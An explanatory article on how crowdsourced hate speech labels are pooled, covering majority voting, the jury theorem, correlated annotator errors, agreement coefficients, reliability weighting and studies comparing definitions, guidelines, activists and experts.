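# Crowdsourced labels for hate speech and abuse: when pooled judgements are reliable and when they are biased

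## How crowd labelling works and what pooling assumes

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for a group characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Exact definitions vary between studies, and much research uses the broader notion of toxicity, which includes rude, disrespectful or abusive language whether or not it attacks a group. Online platforms carry more hate speech and toxic language than human moderators can read, so researchers and companies train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find them. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Many of these people are crowd workers, annotators who are recruited and paid per task through an online platform and usually have no special training. Any one worker may be careless or have unusual views, so researchers commonly collect several judgements of each item and pool them into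 a single label by a vote or an average.

### From a comment to a training label

Suppose a researcher has collected several thousand comments, including this one from under a news story: "Typical. These people never learn." She wants to know which are hateful, so she posts them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market for very small tasks. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes how it works. She writes a form that shows the comment and asks a question about it, then sets a price and the number of different accounts that should answer. She can restrict the task to workers who have passed a short test, or whose earlier work other clients mostly accepted. Workers choose their tasks and do as many as they like, so a fairly small number of people often do much of the work.

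Two of the three accounts that labelled our comment chose "hateful" and one chose "not hateful". A majority vote gives an item the label that most of its annotators chose, so the comment enters the training data as "hateful", just like a comment on which all three agreed. The researcher could have preserved the disagreement by keeping the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label. Researchers also usually set aside some labelled comments to test the finished classifier. If the crowd made the same mistake in both the training and test labels, a classifier that has learned the mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it.

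Majority voting is also common outside crowd work. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. A simple majority vote was the most common method of settling disagreements, used for 48 datasets, while only 29 datasets involved crowdsourcing. Other teams brought in additional annotators (27 datasets) or met to discuss the disputed cases (eight). The creators of nine datasets dropped items on which annotators disagreed, which makes the data cleaner by removing the hard cases. The creators of 78 datasets reported nothing about the annotators' demographics.

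Few people judge each item, around three in most crowdsourced datasets according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025). Wang and colleagues found that when different annotators see different items, most datasets assign two annotators per item and some assign up to five. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, used specially trained native speakers because suitable annotators could not be found on the usual platforms, but it also took the majority of three or four labels.

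Much of the confidence in such small crowds comes from Snow and colleagues. They bought ten labels per item on five language tasks, a total of 21,690 labels for $25.82, and compared them with expert labels. In one task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. Averaging the ratings of four workers was enough, on average, to match a single expert's agreement with the other experts. Anger needed only two workers and surprise needed nine, while even ten were not enough for fear. In another task, workers chose which sense of the word "president" a text used. The majority disagreed with the expert label on one of 177 examples, by nine votes to one, and inspection showed that the expert label was wrong.

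None of the five tasks concerned hate or abuse. Competent readers hardly differ on the sense of "president" in a sentence. Rating emotion is closer to judging abuse, but experts agreed only moderately on it, with an average correlation of 0.58. The study is good evidence that a few untrained people can stand in for an expert when a question has a settled answer, but it gives much weaker support for using three votes to label whether a remark is hateful.

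### Why adding votes can help

The mathematical argument for pooling dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved what is now called his jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern statement. A group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. If each voter has the same probability of picking the correct answer, greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the chance that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty.

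If each annotator is right with probability p, the majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When each annotator is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three annotators, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. This is a large gain for a few cents per comment. When p is below one half, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate. If each annotator is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three annotators, 32% with five and 25% with eleven.

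An annotator who is right about most comments can still do worse than chance, with an accuracy of 40% or lower, on particular kinds of comment. They may misjudge nearly all comments that use an unfamiliar dialect, for example, or a coded phrase that only insiders recognise. For such comments, the theorem predicts that adding similar annotators will make the pooled label less accurate.

### Errors that annotators share

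Crowd workers' errors can be correlated even though the workers never see one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that votes that don't influence each other still correlate if they have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts, or the same distracting conditions. For example, workers who read a comment without the news story above it all lack the same information, and workers who grew up with the same stereotype may all miss the same insult.

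A short calculation gives the cost. Let v be the variance of one annotator's error and r the correlation between the errors of any two annotators. The average of n errors then has variance v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, whereas n independent errors would average out to a variance of v/n. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out, equating the first expression with v divided by an effective number of annotators gives

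effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten annotators whose errors correlate at r = 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones. A hundred are worth 4.8, and no crowd, however large, is worth more than 1/r, or 5. The general point that dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones goes back at least to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985).

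*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers one estimate of r among human annotators, from a different task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. These figures probably overstate how independent the labels are, because Kohli counted an answer as correct when it matched the majority of 100 annotators, so mistakes that most people make were not counted.

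The effective number describes how steady the vote share is, which does not determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* explicitly warns of this. Two invented crowds show the difference. In both, an annotator is right 70% of the time overall, and errors correlate at about 0.24.

- In the first crowd, all annotators follow one common cue on 24% of comments, and the cue is itself right 70% of the time. On the remaining comments they judge independently.
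- In the second crowd, five comments in six are straightforward and each annotator gets them right 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and each annotator gets it right only 20% of the time.

| Annotators per comment | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, common cue | Majority right, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% | 79% |
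| 11 | 92% | 87% | 83% |
| No limit | 100% | 93% | 83% |

With three annotators, the usual number, the last two columns are the same, and neither is far from the independent case. The differences appear only as the crowd grows. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result behind the bottom row: as the number of voters increases, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the situation misleads most of them. In the last column, that happens for one comment in six. Averaging cancels mistakes only when they point in different directions. On these comments most annotators make the same mistake, so paying for more similar annotators makes the labels more stable but not correct, and the wrong answer settles at 80% of the vote.

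### What agreement coefficients measure

Researchers seldom know the correct labels, so they often report how well annotators agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide, since two people who label nearly everything "not hateful" will agree nearly all the time. Agreement coefficients correct for the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and rating scales. For all three, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

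The table shows three invented pairs of annotators, each with 100 comments. Within each pair, both use "hateful" equally often.

| Pair | Both say hateful | Both say not hateful | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate is common | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Hate is rare | 2 | 88 | 10 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |
| Both misread a slur | 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 50% | 0.92 |

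Where hate is rare, the pair agrees more often than the pair above it but has a much lower kappa, because the two annotators agree on only two of the twelve comments that either of them called hateful. Raw agreement and kappa can also differ widely in real data. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a hate speech labelling experiment in which raw agreement was 73.9% in one group of annotators and 93.7% in another. The kappas were 0.20 and 0.78, a far wider gap than the percentages suggest.

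The two annotators with the highest kappa may be making the same mistakes. Suppose that 20 of the 48 comments they both call hateful are friendly uses of a slur among members of the group it names, which the project's rule expressly permits. Both annotators have misread all 20, but their kappa is still 0.92. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so a shared error raises kappa as much as a shared correct label. Low agreement is easier to interpret when annotators are applying a rule, because if two of them disagree, either at least one has applied the rule wrongly or the rule has a gap. If the project asks for opinions, disagreement doesn't imply either problem. Röttger and colleagues point out that agreement can then at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators worked.

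### Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability

When all votes count equally, a careless worker has as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, using only the votes. Much later work builds on it. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and counts how often each annotator says "hateful" when the provisional label is "hateful" and when it is "not hateful". It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every comment, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

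Snow and colleagues explain the result as a weighted vote. In the simplest version, an annotator with accuracy a gets the weight log(a/(1 − a)). The weight is positive for someone who is right more than half the time, zero for someone who answers at random, and negative for someone who is usually wrong. They calibrated the weights on a small set of expert labels, which Dawid and Skene's original method does not need. The weighted vote was more accurate than plain voting by about four percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another, so weighting works when the errors come from ordinary carelessness.

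Pooling works less well when the annotators who disagree with the rest have a reason to. Suppose five annotators label 20 comments, eight of which attack a minority in coded language. Annotators D and E belong to that minority and recognise the code, while A, B and C do not.

| Annotators | 6 openly hateful comments | 8 coded comments | 6 harmless comments | "Hateful" votes against the majority label |
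|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | hateful | not hateful | not hateful | 0 of 14 |
| D, E | hateful | hateful | not hateful | 8 of 14 |

The majority labels all eight coded comments "not hateful". Measured against these labels, A, B and C look perfect, while D and E seem to wrongly flag more than half of the harmless comments. Adding one imaginary answer of each kind to every count keeps any rate from being zero. A "hateful" vote from A then multiplies the odds that a comment is hateful by 14, while the same vote from D multiplies them by only about 1.6. The method next recalculates the coded comments, treating both labels as equally likely beforehand. It gives each comment a probability of more than 99% of being harmless, even though the vote was three to two. Further rounds barely change these results.

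The error also affects new comments. If A, D and E call the next one hateful and B and C do not, a simple majority vote labels it hateful. The weighted vote puts the probability that it is hateful at only 38% and overturns the majority, because D and E now have a bad record. The earlier votes would be identical if D and E were oversensitive and the eight comments were innocent, so the votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The method assumes that most annotators are right. It also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, but A, B and C do not.

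In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in real data using three ways of scoring annotators, including MACE, a probabilistic model in the Dawid-Skene tradition that estimates each annotator's competence. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered still contained the answers of known spammers, which the test required. One had 350 items labelled for harmful language, and the other was an opinion survey of Mechanical Turk workers. The scoring methods often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in. Removing more than about 5% of annotators with any of the three methods moved the average label further from the average among genuine annotators.

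This is partly because most of the known spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other annotators, and those who did stand out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A worker who always chooses the most popular answer agrees with the crowd fairly often. Fleisig and colleagues used only two datasets, and they studied removing annotators, which is harsher than the down-weighting in the example above. Still, their results suggest that a low reliability score in a subjective task is weak evidence of bad work.

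### Why annotators disagree

Whether pooling helps depends on why annotators disagree. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces disagreement about toxicity to differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and randomness. The comment quoted at the beginning, "Typical. These people never learn", can divide annotators for most of these reasons.

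One careless worker may have clicked through without reading the comment. The text is also ambiguous, because "these people" could mean government ministers or migrants. The news story would probably resolve that, but the form left it out. The instructions may be vague on whether a sneer at a group counts as hateful if it neither names the group nor uses an insult. Two annotators could also understand the comment in the same way and rank it equally against others, but one may have a lower threshold for "hateful". Finally, annotators may hold different values and disagree on whether contempt for a group is hateful in itself or only when it comes with a threat or a slur.

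To help sort these cases, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement made up of the true value plus three errors: one that belongs to the item, one from an annotator's stable tendencies, and one from momentary slips, such as those due to tiredness. Adding annotators averages out the slips. It averages out stable tendencies only if the crowd is mixed, so that strict and lenient people offset each other. If everyone recruited is lenient, the pooled label will be lenient too. The item's error remains because everyone reads the same obscure sentence, so showing annotators the news story would improve the label for our comment more than collecting another ten votes.

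Differences in values are hard to fit into this scheme because it is unclear what the single true answer would be. Chew and colleagues allow for this with a second version of the model, in which each annotator can have their own true answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise from disagreement that remains. Real datasets mix the two kinds, and both appear as the same two-to-one votes.

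### Three meanings of a correct label

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. For hate speech, that answer could be at least three things: how a written rule classifies the comment, what a stated population thinks of it, or whether its target group, the people it is about, experience it as harmful. If workers are asked only "Is this hateful?", each one chooses which of these to judge, and the vote may combine answers to different questions. Wang and colleagues observe that majority voting assumes that a single truth is obtainable and desirable, and that consensus reflects it. How hard it is for a crowd to meet these assumptions depends on which of the three a project is trying to measure.

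The theorem applies fairly directly to rule-based labelling, which Röttger and colleagues call the prescriptive approach. Annotators set aside their own views and apply a written rule, as a moderator applies a company's policy. An answer can be wrong, and a vote can correct it if annotators read the rule correctly more often than not on every kind of comment and do not all misread the same clause. Disagreement is useful here because it points to a mistake or a gap in the rule. Gaps are hard to avoid. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Pooling cannot show that the rule is a good one. Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a detailed rule makes annotators agree more.

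If the correct label is what a population thinks, labelling becomes a survey. In opinion-based labelling, which Röttger and colleagues call descriptive, annotators give their own view, and an attentive person cannot be mistaken about that. Errors come from which people are asked and how many. Pooling has to estimate the share of the population that finds a comment hateful, so the annotators must resemble the population, and the natural output is a distribution of labels. A majority vote among three annotators gives only a crude estimate of that share. If 40% of the population finds a comment hateful, three people drawn at random will return a majority for "hateful" 35% of the time. Röttger and colleagues think a representative distribution takes dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds, though the number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

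Harm to the target group is the hardest of the three for an ordinary crowd to judge, because few of the annotators may belong to that group. If the group makes up 10% of the pool, five randomly chosen annotators will include no member of it 59% of the time, and members will form a majority less than 1% of the time. The other annotators are guessing at an experience they do not have, and if they tend to guess wrong in the same direction, a bigger crowd will outvote the target group more reliably. Pooling can only work here if the project recruits from the group, or at least keeps its members' answers separate. Even then, a vote may be unsuitable because members differ among themselves, and a comment that seriously distresses a quarter of them has done harm even if the majority would label it harmless.

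## Tweets about refugees: whether a definition makes annotators agree

If annotators disagree because each has a different idea of hate speech, giving them a definition should help. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this on German tweets about the European refugee crisis. They searched Twitter for ten hashtags that could easily be used to insult, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome, and collected 13,766 tweets, mostly from February and March 2016. After they removed retweets, replies, near-duplicates, tweets with links or pictures and tweets that were hard to understand, 541 remained.

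Six researchers labelled these tweets first, with two labelling each tweet. They knew the published definitions of hate speech, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does little harm. The usual definitions leave open whether a sweeping and perhaps unfair generalisation, such as "the refugees will live off our money", is enough to count as hate speech.

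### With and without Twitter's definition

Ross and colleagues then showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users, randomly assigned to one of two surveys. In one, 25 people saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and used it to judge the tweets. In the other, 31 people saw no definition and relied on their own opinion. Everyone answered the same three questions about each tweet.

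| | With the definition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech? (share of "yes") | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Should Twitter ban it? (share of "yes") | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Offensiveness, from 1 to 6 (mean) | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Only one of the three differences in the table, the one about bans, was statistically significant. People who saw the definition gave the same answer to the first two questions in all but 18 of 500 cases, and Ross and colleagues conclude that these people had changed their own opinions to match the definition.

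A more mundane explanation is that Twitter's text is itself a prohibition ("You may not promote violence against or directly attack or threaten other people"), so anyone who decides that a tweet falls under it has more or less decided that it should be banned. People who were not shown the text treated hatefulness and banning as separate questions, and wanted to ban fewer than half as many tweets as they called hateful.

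### Unreliable individuals and stable averages

For each tweet, Ross and colleagues also calculated the share of each group that called it hate speech. The two sets of shares correlated at 0.895, which seems hard to reconcile with such low alphas.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 20% of people find tweet A hateful, 40% find tweet B hateful and 60% find tweet C hateful. Two people picked at random will disagree about B 48% of the time, so agreement between individuals is poor. But almost any random group of 25 people will rank C above A, because averaging their judgements largely cancels the differences between individuals and keeps the differences between tweets.

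A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, makes the link more exact. If single judgements agree at level α, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at roughly

nα / (1 + (n − 1)α).

With α between 0.18 and 0.29 and groups of 25 and 31, this predicts a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.92. The observed 0.895 is therefore about what we would expect even when annotators agree this little, provided both groups are judging much the same thing. The averages were stable because each combined at least 25 opinions. With three annotators per tweet, the usual number, the predicted correlation is only 0.40 to 0.55.

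This is fairly good evidence that a large enough group can produce a repeatable ranking of tweets from less to more hateful. It is much weaker evidence that yes-or-no labels are repeatable, because a correlation isn't affected by how often each group calls tweets hateful overall. If one group had called every tweet hateful 20 percentage points more often, the correlation would have been the same, but more tweets would have passed the 50% mark for a majority vote.

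Something as trivial as question order can change the share of tweets that annotators label as hate speech. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after. That gap is about as large as the one between Ross and colleagues' two groups.

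The ranking could also be wrong, because both groups will rank a coded insult low if most people miss it. With only 20 tweets, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.96, and 56 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the definition on agreement. Ross and colleagues suggest predicting how hateful a tweet is instead of whether it is hateful, and giving annotators more detailed instructions.

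### A short definition against detailed rules

The agreement figures in the previous section come from an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, which tested how much detailed instructions help. They used 200 English tweets from an existing hate speech dataset, all of which had split the three original annotators two to one. Half had a majority for "hateful" and half had a majority against. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Each group labelled all 200 tweets but received different instructions.

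| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed rules | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using full written guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

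The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, which fits what Ross and colleagues found. The same tweets tended to divide both groups, so people with only a short definition probably fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines produced high agreement on tweets that Röttger and colleagues had chosen because they were contested.

The prompt for the detailed-rules group also included a sentence asking people to disregard their own feelings, which is missing from the printed prompt for the short-definition group. That sentence seems unlikely to explain much of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the detailed rules.

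### Which changes in wording matter

Detailed guidelines contain more explanation than a short definition, and they may also change what the label covers. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in a preregistered experiment on bias in news articles. Each of 354 Americans received one of three definitions of each type of bias, in either a short or a long version.

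Ratings clearly depended on what the definition covered. For "linguistic bias", the mean rating on a six-point scale was 3.77 when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The definition's length mattered much less. Long versions raised the mean for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 but had no detectable effect on the other three types. Agreement among people given the same definition was low, with an overall alpha of 0.39, and only slightly higher for long versions (0.40) than short ones (0.35).

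The long versions added explanation and examples but deliberately left out borderline cases. My best guess is that guidelines raise agreement mainly by telling annotators how to label borderline cases, and that a longer explanation of the general idea does little. That would reconcile this result with Röttger and colleagues', but neither experiment tests it directly, and what holds for media bias may not hold for hate speech.

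Written guidelines don't guarantee agreement either. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied German comments about immigration on political parties' TikTok accounts, material similar to that of Ross and colleagues. In a first trial, ten annotators with written guidelines answered a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. Kappa was only 0.175. The annotators seemed to distinguish inconsistently between criticising a policy and attacking a group.

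The team kept the guidelines but split the question in two. Annotators now said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Alpha for the resulting label was 0.49 on 200 comments and 0.43 on a further 950. Splitting the question may well have helped, but the team also used new annotators and screened them. It dropped one person who agreed too little with the others, which almost automatically raises agreement.

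*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement under another written rule, Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Three native speakers applied the policy to each tweet, labelling it hateful, offensive or neutral, and reached a kappa of 0.50. The 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment therefore looks more like a good result than a typical one, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

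Instructions can also make annotators agree less. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people for their own views of invented posts about immigration, religion and gender. Some first talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic, and could then consult a short summary of what they had said while labelling. Their mean harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, against 2.78 for the others, and they agreed less with one another (alpha of 0.066, against 0.111).

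Munir and colleagues count the lower agreement as a success because they want to capture the range of interpretations. They wrote the posts to divide readers, so only the difference in alpha between the groups is informative. Some of the rise in harm ratings could come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

### Who decides once there is a rule

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, whoever wrote the detailed guidelines had already settled much of the question that had divided people. The annotators who received those guidelines were therefore answering a different question, and their labels don't show which tweets were really hateful.

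Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing guidelines means choosing one belief to encode, and they warn that the choice may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. They also point out the advantage that anyone can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with three unexplained votes.

People running a project often take their definition from earlier work. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found that the creators of 71 had done this, while those of 41 gave their own definition and those of 23 reported none. They argue that researchers' values shape the categories even when the instructions discourage annotators from using their own values.

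Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025. The new text allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" (Fortune, 2025). Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, notes that the rewrite also dropped the statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. Annotators who apply Meta's rules faithfully must now accept a post that calls gay people mentally ill. They could agree perfectly under either set of rules, though the post and its effect on gay readers are the same.

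Whoever writes the rule makes only some of the judgements. Hakimi and colleagues' annotators agreed better on whether a comment referred to immigration (alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it portrayed immigrants negatively (0.43 to 0.49), so they still had a good deal to decide for themselves.

Pooling seems to work reasonably well for this remainder. A domain expert answered the same two questions for 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split. This suggests the crowd mostly interpreted the rule as an expert would.

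### Whether hate speech is a matter of taste

Röttger and colleagues write that there is "no single objective truth" about what is hateful, although some beliefs are more widely accepted than others. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) similarly treats every annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective. This approach, known as perspectivism, usually aims to preserve the label distribution.

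Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object that it gives equal standing to every position on racism or sexism. They think the mistake comes from confusing hate with offence. Offence is personal. An American is more likely than a European to be offended by a burning American flag, and neither is wrong. Racism and sexism, however, rest on stereotypes that a society shares and that researchers can catalogue. Whether a remark uses such a stereotype depends on the remark's culture and period, not on how an individual reader feels. The claim that women need protection may offend few people, but it still treats women as weaker.

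On this view, much of the disagreement in hate speech data is about how offensive a remark is, and some comes from annotators who don't recognise the stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling offence and hate separately, and asking whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group. Ross and colleagues' results give some support to asking separate questions, since people who were given no definition called many tweets hateful but would not ban them.

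Perspectivists can agree with Cercas Curry and colleagues that some labels are wrong. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes cases with several valid answers from errors such as misread guidelines or lapses of attention. The two camps disagree about the annotator who reads carefully and still sees nothing sexist in a sexist stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues would call that a failure of competence, while a perspectivist might record it as a valid minority or majority view.

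Low agreement can't settle this, because people also disagree about hard questions that have answers. Evidence on what annotators notice is more useful, but still ambiguous. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators labelled "hate" and others "offensive". In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two people had highlighted substantially the same words. They seem to have reacted to the same thing but classified it differently. This could be because their values differ or because the categories are blurred, as Cercas Curry and colleagues complain.

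I find the cultural account a persuasive reason not to treat every label as equally good, but it is hard to apply because somebody has to determine what the culture's norms imply for a particular tweet. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that no guidelines can replace lived experience, so they would recruit subject experts or people who have that experience. But these people can disagree with each other as much as anyone else.

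In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 annotators judged posts containing slurs that some members of the annotators' own communities have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. Agreement was low, with alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. The sample was small, the researchers recruited it through networks for people in AI, and the posts often gave little indication of who was speaking. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that belonging to a group guarantees the right answer.

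Annotators from the same region do not agree much either. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English comments for offensiveness. Agreement within the eight world regions was between 0.09 and 0.14, barely higher than agreement between people from different regions. Three features of the study weaken this evidence against the cultural account. The question was about offence, where Cercas Curry and colleagues expect people to differ. A region of several countries is also a crude stand-in for a culture, and the researchers had picked half of the comments because they were likely to divide people.

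Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that norms are unclear in borderline cases and that belonging to the target group doesn't always make an annotator competent. A project that follows their approach therefore needs an independent way to tell which annotators are competent, which they don't supply. Without one, there may be a correct answer that nobody running the project can identify.

The choice between the two views changes what a vote can show. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators see nothing wrong with the remark that women need to be protected. The vote may accurately measure how many people find the remark offensive, but on Cercas Curry and colleagues' account, those 80 annotators all make the same mistake about whether it is sexist.

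## Activists and crowd workers labelling the same tweets

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, who might be expected to recognise racism and sexism, with labels from an ordinary crowd. The activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, using a checklist that Waseem and Dirk Hovy had written for an earlier dataset. They could skip a tweet if they were unsure. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower, recruited without any selection, then labelled the same tweets but could not skip any.

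| | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.41% | 13.08% | 0.70% | 84.19% |
| Crowd, majority vote | 5.80% | 19.00% | 1.50% | 71.94% |
| Crowd, unanimous tweets only | 0.69% | 14.02% | 0.11% | 85.15% |

By majority vote, the crowd workers gave 26% of the tweets one of the three hateful labels, compared with 15% for the activists. The activists therefore left unflagged at least two in five of the tweets that the crowd flagged. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) suggests that untrained workers over-label because they react to keywords. The instructions may also have differed, since Waseem describes giving the checklist to the activists but does not mention giving it to the crowd.

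The two groups appear to have applied different standards. The workers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57, but their majority agreed with the activists at only 0.34. If the workers had shared the activists' standard and made only random mistakes, their majority should have agreed with the activists more than the workers agreed with one another.

In two later studies, the crowd workers' majority label agreed with experts more than pairs of workers agreed with each other. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments, average agreement between pairs of workers was 0.47, while agreement between the majority and an expert was 0.73. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, gave crowd workers and experts the same detailed guidelines for Reddit comments. Agreement was 0.36 between pairs of workers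 and 0.58 between the majority and the experts' joint label.

Another possibility is that Waseem's activists were inconsistent. Waseem treated them all as one annotator to protect their privacy, so the extent of their disagreement is unknown. Experts on sexism can disagree. The annotators for *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abusive conversations with chatbots, all had a background in gender studies, yet their alpha for sexism was only 0.63, partly because some of them regarded all sexual harassment as sexist.

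Different experts might also have produced different labels. Waseem and Hovy had already labelled 2,876 of the tweets for their earlier dataset. The average kappa between their labels and the new ones from activists and crowd workers was 0.14, though they had flagged only 96 of these tweets and kappa is often low when one label is so rare. In the vast majority of disagreements, Waseem and Hovy had found hate speech and the new annotators had not. The crowd therefore labelled too much as hate speech by the activists' standard, but too little by Waseem and Hovy's.

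### Sending disputed tweets to experts

Where the workers were unanimous, their agreement with the activists rose to 0.70. Waseem therefore proposed relying on the crowd for these tweets and asking experts to concentrate on the rest. This would leave less labelling for activists, who can be hard to recruit, as *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) points out. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) describes a similar procedure for a dataset of sexist posts, in which three trained women, rather than crowd workers, labelled each post and experts settled the disagreements.

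However, Waseem's workers were unanimous mostly on easy cases, and they labelled about 85% of the unanimous tweets "neither". Waseem does not report how many tweets were unanimous, but it can be at most 84% (71.94/85.15), because every tweet with a unanimous vote for "neither" also has a majority for "neither", and only 71.94% of all tweets do. Experts reviewing the tweets without a unanimous vote would therefore still have had to check at least about nine in ten of the tweets that the majority called racist, and at least 38% of those it called sexist.

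The workload could be heavy for other datasets too. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* re-analyses HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and normal posts, and finds that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 35.5% of normal posts, 50.5% of hateful posts and 67.9% of offensive posts.

Referring split items to an expert works well if the crowd is divided on the items it gets wrong. This was largely true for Hakimi and colleagues. Their expert disagreed with the majority label on 14 comments, and would have found 11 of them by reading only the comments on which the crowd was split, about a third of the sample.

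For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) collected 1,851 tweets with pictures from the online network of a young gang member in Chicago. Two local experts, a community member and an outreach worker, labelled the tweets for aggression, loss and substance use, as did two social work students. The students were better prepared than a typical crowd, as they had spent a week observing users from the dataset and had received feedback on 100 practice posts. Even so, they found aggression in only 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets, while the local experts found it in 13.4% and 20.3%.

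The students disagreed about aggression on 5.7% of the tweets. The published rates imply that on about 18% of the tweets, both students saw no aggression but at least one local expert did. These tweets make up roughly three quarters of those that either expert called aggressive. Sending experts only the tweets the students disagreed on would have missed all of them.

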